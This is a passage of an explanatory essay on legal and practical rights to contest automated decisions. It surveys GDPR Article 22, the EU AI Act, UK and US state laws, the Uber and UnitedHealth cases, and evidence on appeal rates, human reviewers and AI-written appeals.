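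Article 22 binds both companies and public bodies. They normally have a month to respond to a request and can extend this by two more months. Someone who gets no satisfactory answer can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court, where they can also claim compensation. The authority can fine the organisation up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The right to contest is an open standard and almost purely procedural on Kaminski and Urban's axes.

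In December 2023, the Court of Justice closed a gap in Article 22 in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. A lender had refused a woman a loan after Schufa gave her a poor score. Schufa argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, Article 22 would have applied to neither company, because the lender had a human in the process and Schufa could claim it had decided nothing. Regulators apply the article to ordinary transactions. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes, PPC Land reports.

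The ruling might help someone in Pepita Ceelie's position. If officials nearly always investigate the people with the highest scores, they arguably draw strongly on the scores. But she would also have to show that an investigation affects her as significantly as a refused loan would, and the ruling doesn't settle whether it does.

The article may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. A company could then automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament have to wait until Parliament also has a position, according to the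 Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present text applies until the Council and Parliament agree.

### Uber's automatic suspensions

Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. If it flagged possible fraud, it automatically suspended the driver's account. Low ratings also led to suspension, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. Drivers could lose their income from Uber before anyone there had looked at their case.

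French drivers took the problem to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. In 2020 it filed a collective complaint with the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 of them. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint also covered the information Uber gave drivers and its transfers of their data outside the EU. The Dutch data protection authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

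The Dutch regulator dealt with the complaint in parts. In December 2023 it fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly, and in July 2024 it fined the company €290 million for the data transfers. On 17 August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for automating driver suspensions. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that this was the second-largest fine under the GDPR.

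The authority's reasoning followed the wording of Article 22. The suspensions were solely automated because no human took part in them, and they affected drivers significantly because drivers can't earn money through Uber while their accounts are blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

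This reasoning applies whether or not the drivers had committed fraud or driven badly. Uber may remove bad drivers, just as an employer may dismiss someone for poor work, but it had to do so lawfully. This kind of requirement is typical of a procedural right.

Uber has appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and saying that its policies include human review. In support, it said that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but that count covers only one year and leaves out fraud suspensions and temporary suspensions for low ratings. The authority has not published a total, and press accounts differ on the period at issue, which PPC Land gives as 2018 to 2022 and The Next Web as 2020 to 2022.

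Fines under the GDPR depend on the size of the company as well as the harm. Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the authority could have fined it up to €1.78 billion. It chose a little under half of that. The outcome of the appeal is uncertain. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled by courts or was being challenged by companies.

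The Uber case took six years from the complaint to the fine. The fine goes to the state, so drivers who want compensation have to make a separate claim. Still, the authority says that Uber has stopped the practice, which helps drivers who never complained. By contrast, Australians who won individual Robodebt appeals had their own debts cancelled, but the scheme continued.

### Articles 85 and 86 of the AI Act

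If an Uber employee had considered each suspension before it took effect, Article 22 of the GDPR would not have applied. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could still apply, because it covers decisions that people make with the help of AI.

The article applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, hiring, managing workers and assessing eligibility for essential public benefits. A person can use it when a deployer's decision based on such a system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026) and for the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover AI in critical infrastructure or apply where other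 EU law already provides an explanation, and it has no deadline.

Hirsbrunner and colleagues, in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, see the Act as extending the right to contest to cover partly automated decisions. That reading seems generous, because Article 86 covers the explanation, the fourth step of Lyons and colleagues' procedure, but doesn't require the deployer to reconsider the decision. The applicant must find a right to a review elsewhere, perhaps in consumer or employment law.

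Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation with reason to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products obey the rules. The complainant doesn't have to be personally affected, so a trade union or a journalist could complain. The authority takes complaints into account in its work, but it doesn't have to rule on individual decisions, such as those about a person's loan or benefits.

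In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the law that would support these rights. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved most duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change Articles 85 and 86. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the Act's general starting date also stayed the same. People have therefore had both rights on paper since 2 August 2026.

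It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The postponed sections include the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so a deployer can argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. They also include the duty to tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them, and people who don't know this are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

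Article 111(2) makes matters worse by applying the Act to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the new date "only if" the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this excludes every system in use today. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private lenders have no final deadline. If a developer first sells a scoring product in November 2027, a lender could buy the same version in 2029 without taking on the new duties.

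A court might not read the Act so literally. Lawmakers chose which sections to postpone and did not include Article 86, which would be odd if they wanted it to have no effect for another 16 months. Article 85 has more immediate uses, since the Act's bans on practices such as some kinds of social scoring have applied since February 2025.

### The British version

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, gives organisations more legal grounds for automating significant decisions. Companies can now rely on their "legitimate interests", which cover many ordinary business purposes, as the law firm Mills & Reeve explains in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such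 as information about health or ethnicity.

In return, the organisation has to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. EU law forbids these decisions with some exceptions, whereas British law permits most of them but gives people a right to appeal. Our applicant might notice little difference, because a lender in the EU can often rely on the contract exception and must give her similar safeguards. A driver suspended by software would notice more, because the British approach more readily allows the review to come after the suspension. Mills & Reeve caution that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in Britain either.

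The British right is also a procedural standard, but the Act lets ministers make it more like a rule by defining in regulations when human involvement counts as meaningful. Since June 2026, organisations have had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days. The regulator can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Benefit claimants may find older benefits law more useful than the new data protection safeguards. The safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and the DWP says its staff make the decisions. But a claimant who disagrees with a Universal Credit decision can ask the DWP to reconsider it and then appeal to an independent tribunal, whether or not software was involved. Benefits law also gives the tribunal rules on who is entitled to what, which data protection law does not.

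### Colorado and California

Across the United States, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to notify an applicant of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and entitles her to the specific reasons for a refusal. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute errors in the report, which the reporting agency normally has 30 days to investigate. These rules would work well for correcting a wrong address or an unpaid bill that wasn't hers, but they don't entitle her to have a human reconsider the loan.

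Two states have written broader rules, but people can't rely on either until January 2027. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in 2026 with SB 26-189. The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing and loans. After an unfavourable decision, the deployer (the organisation using the technology) has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The person affected can correct wrong personal data and ask for a meaningful human review, but the deployer has to provide the review only to the extent "commercially reasonable". Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the person can't sue under it if the deployer refuses a request.

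California's privacy agency completed its rules in September 2025. They apply to larger businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about work, housing, education, health care or lending. A business must tell people in advance that it uses the technology and let them opt out. If someone asks, it must also explain how the technology worked in their case, normally within 45 days.

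A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. It can also refuse an opt-out in hiring if the technology only assesses how well people would do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A rejected candidate may therefore get neither an opt-out nor an appeal. The agency and the attorney general enforce the rules. Government bodies are exempt, so the rules wouldn't cover a case like Ceelie's. Most customer data covered by federal financial privacy law is also exempt, so they probably wouldn't cover our loan applicant either.

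California's legislature tried to go further for workers in 2025, when it passed SB 7, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, partly because he found its notice requirements too broad. McNerney introduced another bill on the subject, SB 947, in 2026.

The table compares the laws that give people rights against automated decisions in general.

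| Law | When it applies | What the person can get | Time limit | Type of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Human intervention, a say, a chance to contest | Usually one month | Standard, procedural |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on a high-risk system | An explanation | None | Standard, procedural, without a review |
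| AI Act, Article 85 | Suspected breach of the Act | A complaint to an authority | None | Standard, procedural, without a personal ruling |
| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention, a chance to contest | 30 days to acknowledge a complaint | Standard, procedural |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology materially influences an important decision | Explanation, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable | 30 days for the explanation | Partly a rule; wrong data is a substantive ground |
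| California's privacy rules | Technology replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Notice, explanation, and often an opt-out or appeal | Normally 45 days for the explanation | Mostly a rule, procedural |

### When does a human count?

The GDPR, the British Act and California's rules all offer human review as the remedy for an automated decision, but human involvement before the decision can put a case outside their scope. An applicant may therefore lose her right to a careful human review because an employee carelessly reviewed her file before the decision.

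*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if the employee rubber-stamps the recommendation. The applicant can't easily tell whether the employee did so, because the refusal letter would be the same either way.

European data protection authorities have said since 2018 that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by giving a human a token role. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 adds that reviewers must use their power to overrule the system when a case calls for it. California's definition of human involvement similarly requires the person to know how to interpret the output, examine it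 along with other relevant information, and have the authority to decide differently.

Drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud challenged the decisions in court. Uber said that employees in Kraków had reviewed the drivers' files before the dismissals. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 an appeal court found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had to prove what its staff did, which mattered because the drivers could not have known.

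These definitions still leave room for a poor review. Suppose Uber removes drivers whose average rating falls below 4.5, and a qualified employee with full authority reviews the case of a driver rated 4.3. If she sees only the average, she can do little except agree. If she also reads the customers' comments and half complain about roadworks, she has a reason to overrule the software. The requirement to consider other relevant information is therefore at least as important as formal authority. We need evidence about appeals to know whether reviewers actually correct mistakes.

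Article 86 and Colorado's law avoid the problem with "solely" because they cover decisions that humans make with a system's help. But Colorado's law now ties human review to what is commercially reasonable, which lets deployers argue about cost. The earlier 2024 law would have required human review in most appeals where this was "technically feasible", which it nearly always is.

Suppose a lender refuses loans to 10,000 people a month, and each review takes an employee 15 minutes at $40 an hour. If 2 per cent ask for a review, the lender needs 50 hours and pays $2,000, a cost it could hardly call unreasonable. If half of them ask, it needs 1,250 hours and pays $50,000. The lender can more plausibly call the cost unreasonable as more people object, even though a sudden rise in objections may be the first sign that its system has gone wrong.

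## Who appeals, and do appeals correct mistakes?

Most people who could ask for a review don't. Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Its insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment begins, which is called prior authorisation. In 2024 they refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, and patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of those refusals, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF. The insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed refusals, at least in part. They therefore changed about 380,000 decisions, while 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the data don't separate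 those refusals from the rest.

For 2025, insurers had to publish percentages on their own websites. The six largest refused 12 per cent of non-urgent requests and reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed against, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). This may not be a fall from 80.7 per cent, because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so KFF weighted them by their number of members.

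### What a reversal rate leaves out

Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 requests, people appeal against 10 per cent of the refusals, and 80 per cent of the appeals succeed. The appeals have changed 8,000 decisions. Nobody has reviewed the 90,000 refusals that were not appealed, so we cannot infer from the success rate what share of all refusals were wrong. The table shows how much that share depends on those 90,000, assuming that every successful appeal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal concerned a correct refusal.

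| Share of unappealed refusals that are wrong | Mistakes left uncorrected | Share of all mistakes that appeals correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 64% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 31% |
| 80% | 72,000 | 10% |

People who appeal an insurer's refusal aren't a random sample of those refused. Someone with a strong case is more likely to appeal, which would make unappealed refusals correct more often than appealed ones. But a patient may also be too ill to fight a bad refusal.

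Finding out how often refusals are wrong requires re-examining a random sample of them. The inspector general of the US health department did this with 250 refusals from one week in June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019 people appealed against 7.5 per cent of refusals and won about four times in five, so appeals reversed roughly 6 per cent of all refusals. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, appeals would have corrected slightly less than half of the mistakes. The comparison is rough because the sample was small, but it suggests that most unappealed refusals were correct and that the 80 per cent reversal rate greatly overstates how often insurers are wrong.

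A reversal doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake. The doctor may have left out a document and then sent it with the appeal. The insurer may also have given in to avoid trouble. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's published quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to reverse the refusals that are appealed rather than defend them.

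Reversal rates also vary a lot with the type of care. According to a more recent report by the inspector general, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, 19 insurers refused 12 per cent of requests in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. People appealed against 18 per cent of these refusals, and insurers reversed 95 per cent of the refusals appealed. For long-term care hospitals, people appealed twice as often but won only 36 per cent of the time. Perhaps more of those refusals were correct. But insurers also have more reason to fight those appeals, because a stay in such a hospital costs far more (traditional Medicare pays about $43,000, compared with $16,000 for a skilled nursing facility).

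Appeals on this scale give insurers little financial reason to refuse less often. If people appeal against 18 per cent of refusals, the other 82 per cent stand even if the insurer loses every appeal.

### The UnitedHealth case

UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, reversed 99.7 per cent of its nursing-facility refusals that were appealed, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Its subsidiary naviHealth, which works for UnitedHealth and other insurers, processed half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's review. NaviHealth built nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million earlier ones. The inspector general looked at admissions and didn't examine the program, so the reversal rates don't show how accurate its estimates are.

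Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth over the program nH Predict in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors and threatened to fire staff who did not follow it. The company replies that the program guides families and care providers and does not make coverage decisions, according to Becker’s *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

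The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Social media posts often misreport this as a "90 per cent error rate". On the lawsuit's figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about whether the other 99,800 refusals were correct. The 0.2 per cent is also far below the official appeal rates for Medicare Advantage.

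UnitedHealth tried to have the case dismissed because none of the plaintiffs had completed Medicare's four levels of appeal, which patients normally have to do before they sue. The plaintiffs alleged that the company made this impossible by sending another refusal soon after each appeal a patient won, and by paying the few claims that got close to the final level so that no court could hear them. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let the case continue because further appeals would be futile if the allegations were true. He has not yet decided whether they are.

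He also dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The remaining dispute is mainly about a contract. UnitedHealth's policy documents stated that its clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say the company broke this promise. Whether nH Predict is accurate would therefore not by itself decide the case.

The court's March *Order* (2026) limits what the public will learn from the case. UnitedHealth must hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement, and how an internal AI Review Board oversaw it. The company does not have to hand over the program's source code, data or rules, because the court was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. Without them, the plaintiffs' experts will have trouble testing the program's predictions.

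The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027, four years after they sued. Lokken and several of the other patients have already died.

### Appeals against social media platforms

Content moderation produces far more appeals than health insurance. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users complain to a platform that removes their post, suspends their account or leaves up a post they reported. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's decisions on these complaints, which can't be fully automated. In the Act's first two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions this way and platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them, according to European Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services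 Act* (Pingen, 2026).

This is much lower than the reversal rate in Medicare Advantage, but that doesn't mean platforms make fewer mistakes. Complaining to a platform often takes only a few clicks, so people with weak cases have little reason to hold back. An insurance appeal may require medical records and a letter from a doctor, which discourages weak appeals and some good ones.

Users who are still unhappy can go to a certified out-of-court body. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the best documented, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms, and is free for users. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of which it could consider. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the outcomes.

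| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 |
| Disagreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 |
| Decided for the user because the platform did not send the content | 7,378 |

Users won 88 per cent of the decisions, but most of these wins were defaults, which don't show that the platform was wrong. When the Centre saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time.

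Even the 59 per cent depends heavily on who complained. Nearly half of the content the Centre reviewed was alleged hate speech that platforms had left up, and campaign groups sent in many of these cases. The Centre disagreed with the platforms in 70 per cent of the hate speech cases and 48 per cent of the others. Groups that monitor hate speech know the rules and can choose clear violations, so their success rate shows that platforms miss many such posts, but it doesn't measure how often platforms misjudge an ordinary post.

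Account suspensions were the hardest to challenge. The Centre accepted more than 5,000 of these disputes, but platforms sent the relevant content in fewer than 150. The Centre disagreed with the suspension in 35 per cent of those, though the cases platforms choose to document may not be typical. Everyone else got a default decision, which platforms don't have to follow. The Centre says it hears every week from frustrated users who expected someone to look at their case.

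Winning after a full review may not help either. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in cases brought by three groups that campaign against hate speech, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Individual users sometimes do better. A Czech photographer whose artistic nude had disappeared from Facebook got it back in March 2026, about three months after submitting the dispute.

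The Centre started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. The Centre's results don't show any obvious favouritism towards Facebook and Instagram, though users might suspect it because Meta created and funded that board. For example, the Centre disagreed with 71 per cent of Instagram's decisions to leave up reported content, compared with 63 per cent of TikTok's.

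### Who does not appeal

In Sarah Myers West's survey, 245 social media users had chosen not to appeal, slightly more than had appealed. Some didn't know how, and others didn't expect a reply (*Designing for Contestation*, 2021). Lyons and colleagues add that cost, lack of time and not knowing their rights can deter people who would have to go to court.

These problems are worse for people who depend on the institution they would have to challenge. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) interviewed people seeking land and housing benefits near Chennai in India and affordable housing around Boston in the United States. They also interviewed officials and the lawyers, case managers and charity workers who help applicants. None of these services used algorithms, but governments are developing algorithms for similar decisions. Applicants needed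 clear information about decisions, but it was not enough. They managed to follow up or object mostly because someone helped them throughout the process, well before any refusal.

Karusala and colleagues call this help "accompaniment", a term from the work of the physician Paul Farmer. An adviser who accompanies someone stays with a task until that person considers it finished. By this standard, a charity that emails a claimant the right form hasn't done enough if she can't get the documents the form requires. Karusala and colleagues want agencies to take on more of this burden by preventing wrong refusals and making it easier to object.

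Some people may not feel entitled to object. Karusala and colleagues cite research on people in vulnerable positions whose loans, jobs or diagnoses depended on AI. These people were more likely to feel indebted to the provider, or to accept the AI's authority, than to feel unjustly treated. A borrower who is grateful to an app for lending her money when no bank would is unlikely to contest bad terms.

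Overall appeal rates hide these differences. An insurer could report that 11.5 per cent of its refusals led to appeals even if almost all the appeals came from patients whose doctors employ someone to write the letters. Publishing appeal rates by income, language and type of care would show whether this was happening. Advisers also need tools. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and challenging a system that detects welfare fraud. That seems more promising than giving the same interface to every claimant, because a counsellor who has used it for one client will be quicker with the next.

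### Does the chance to appeal make a decision seem fairer?

Experiments on appeals have had mixed results. In 2020, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues compared several ways of appealing social media moderation decisions with having no appeal, in a large online experiment called *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*. None of the ways of appealing made the decision seem fairer, made the system seem more accountable or trustworthy, or made people feel more in control. In their written appeals, people objected both to the decision and to automated moderation in general, which an appeal against one decision could not change.

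Mireia Yurrita and colleagues got a different result in 2023, when they described a loan decision to 267 people and varied whether the applicant could contest it. Participants thought the procedure was fairer when the applicant could, but human oversight made no detectable difference to how fair they thought it was. Yurrita's participants judged a procedure described to them, whereas Vaccaro's wrote appeals themselves, which may have made them more aware of how little they could achieve.

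The human in the 2023 experiment checked only the decisions the AI was unsure about. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied human involvement again with 223 people and a holiday-rental scenario like the one in their interviews. Participants thought a human working with an AI system was more able and better-intentioned than the system alone. Those who rated the decision-maker as able and honest also tended to rate the process as fair. This suggests that people care more about whether the human seems capable of doing something useful than about whether one is present.

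In a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues, participants repeatedly chose between review procedures, and preferred those with a human reviewer, a chance for the affected person to take part, and a quick answer. They thought a human review in which they could take part was the fairest, partly because it gave them the best chance of winning. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) summarises earlier research on workplaces and courts, which found that people think an appeal is fairer if a new person decides it.

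These experiments measured opinions, not whether the appeals corrected anything, and people can be satisfied with a procedure that has no effect. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke in time thought the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke too late, and then those who never spoke.

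An institution could therefore make its refusals more acceptable by adding an appeal that never changes anything. Vaccaro's results suggest this won't always work, and the frustration of the Appeals Centre's users suggests it stops working once people notice that nothing has happened. But many people appeal only once and never find out how others fared, so an agency that advertises how satisfied people are with its appeals should also publish how many decisions it changed and how many of those changes it carried out.

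### Why human reviewers miss mistakes

Human reviewers are supposed to catch the software's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that most people can't do what the policies expect. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm and to blame a junior official when it fails.

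His evidence includes research on automation bias and experiments he had run with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In the experiments, members of the public estimated the risk that defendants would reoffend or fail to appear in court. Even with an algorithm's advice, participants predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone. They were also bad at judging the algorithm's accuracy, and its advice led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

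The participants weren't judges, but professionals have similar problems. The economist Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky who received risk scores were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. In London, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six police trials of live face recognition that produced 42 matches. Officers dismissed 16 of them as not credible, but of the 22 people they stopped, only eight were the person the system had named.

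Like Laux, Green wants agencies to justify both the algorithm and its human oversight, but he would then let the public approve or reject it. This would stop agencies from using human oversight as an excuse. It would also delay useful systems, and it could hold algorithms to a higher standard than the officials they replace, whose accuracy is often not measured.

His criticism applies most clearly to people who check a stream of outputs before anyone has complained. Someone who decides an appeal has an advantage because the applicant has told her where to look. How much this helps depends on her working conditions.

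Insurers seem to reverse more refusals when every appeal they reject automatically goes to an independent reviewer. In Medicare Advantage, which has this rule, large insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals. They reversed 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither of these markets has automatic outside review. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers look more carefully at appeals. The three markets differ in other ways, so these figures are weak evidence that outside review causes more reversals.

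Reviewers also need time. Plaintiffs suing the insurer Cigna allege that a system called PxDx let its doctors refuse claims in batches, at a rate of about one a second. In October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a California court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

New evidence also helps, such as the customers' comments in the Uber example. When many appeals succeed because they supply the same missing document, asking for it at the start takes less work.

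Finally, the reviewer must be able to change the result. Appeals Centre Europe is independent, has specialist staff and takes an average of 65 days per decision, but platforms can ignore its rulings. If the allegations against UnitedHealth are true, even a binding reversal isn't enough, because the company can refuse the same patient again a few days later. An appeal body could address this by requiring the company to show new medical facts before refusing again.

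### Appeals written with AI

A language model can turn a refusal letter and some medical notes into a competent appeal in a few minutes. In the United States, services such as Counterforce Health, Fight Health Insurance and Claimable now do this for patients. Claimable charges about $40 and has advertised a success rate of about 80 per cent. People who appealed in Medicare Advantage succeeded about as often in 2024. The refusals may be of different kinds, so the comparison doesn't show that the service is useless. Its main benefit may be that it leads people to appeal who otherwise wouldn't have.

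Some evidence suggests that AI widens access. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models had helped write about 18 per cent of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by late 2024. Use was slightly higher in areas where people had less formal education, which is unusual for a new technology. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim studied more than 820,000 complaints to the same agency and found that those probably written with AI were more likely to win some relief from the company. In experiments that varied the writing, they also found that AI made complaints more persuasive, so greater persistence among people who use AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

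AI can make an appeal letter more persuasive without making it more accurate. If reviewers respond to good writing, AI helps people with weak cases as well as those with strong ones, though it removes an unfair advantage that educated people have always had. Language models also sometimes invent legal precedents, and a reviewer who finds one may stop taking the rest of the letter seriously.

The worry that reviewers will be overwhelmed rests more on forecasts than on measurements. In November 2025 the *Guardian* reported that experts feared tools such as Objector, a British service that writes objections to planning applications for £45, could bring the planning system to a halt. In planning, cheap objections can also help well-off homeowners block housing for other people.

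In the earlier example, if the insurer receives 10,000 appeals and spends half an hour on each, it needs 5,000 hours of review. If AI raises the number of appeals to 40,000, the insurer must either pay for 20,000 hours or cut each review to seven and a half minutes. A hurried reviewer is more likely to repeat the original decision, so people who wrote their own letters could end up worse off than before.

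More appeals make wrong refusals more expensive for the insurer, which can avoid much of that expense by refusing fewer valid requests. It could also sort the appeals by the reason for refusal. If 5,000 appeals dispute the same rule, a senior reviewer can spend a week reviewing it and apply the result to everyone the rule affected, including those who never appealed.

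## Which institutions let groups challenge AI?

Most appeals procedures don't oblige an insurer to review a rule, even if 5,000 people appeal against it. The insurer can settle the cases and keep the rule. Some harms also produce hardly any appeals, however good the procedure is.

Small losses spread over many people can go unchallenged. Suppose a delivery app's pay algorithm undercounts distances, costing each of its 50,000 riders €3 a month. The company gains €1.8 million a year. A rider who notices and spends two hours complaining might recover €36 for the year, so most riders sensibly won't complain.

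Other harms are visible only in aggregate. Suppose hiring software rejects 60 per cent of applicants over 50 and 50 per cent of equally good younger ones. Of every 60 older applicants rejected, about 50 would have been rejected even if they were younger. A rejected older applicant who somehow learned these figures would know only that there was about a one in six chance her age had made the difference, which is too little to win an appeal. Comparing 20 older applicants with 20 younger ones wouldn't help much, because a gap of ten percentage points could easily be chance. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

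People who don't know that a system has assessed them can't appeal. Rotterdam scored roughly 30,000 people, and most of them had no reason to ask about it.

Groups can challenge AI more effectively than individuals because they can pool small losses, compare cases and investigate on behalf of people who don't suspect a problem. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, set out three conditions for group challenges: people must be able to organise, power must be divided among bodies, and information must come from more than one source. They take these conditions from democratic theory, including Pettit's, and apply them mainly to companies.

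### Why consultation run by a company is not enough

AI companies have usually responded to demands for a public say by consulting people. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. Meta has tried citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI has funded research on democratic ways to govern AI.

Cohen and Suzor accept that discussion can help people understand complicated policies and one another, but they object that the company still decides who takes part, what they discuss and whether to act on the result. Research they cite suggests that companies tend to ask for quick opinions on narrow matters, such as a user interface, rather than on what to build. A company may also leave out the questions whose answers would be most damaging to it. Because people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, no panel can include everyone the model will affect.

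Voting has a different weakness, since most voters may not notice a harm to a small group. Some technologists favour quadratic voting, which lets people put extra votes behind the issues they care about most. This helps a minority against an indifferent majority, but not against a strongly hostile one.

A company could argue that imperfect consultation is better than none, and Cohen and Suzor would probably agree, since they want public challenges alongside consultation. A company has more reason to listen to its panel if outsiders can publicly challenge it when it doesn't.

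### The capability to organise

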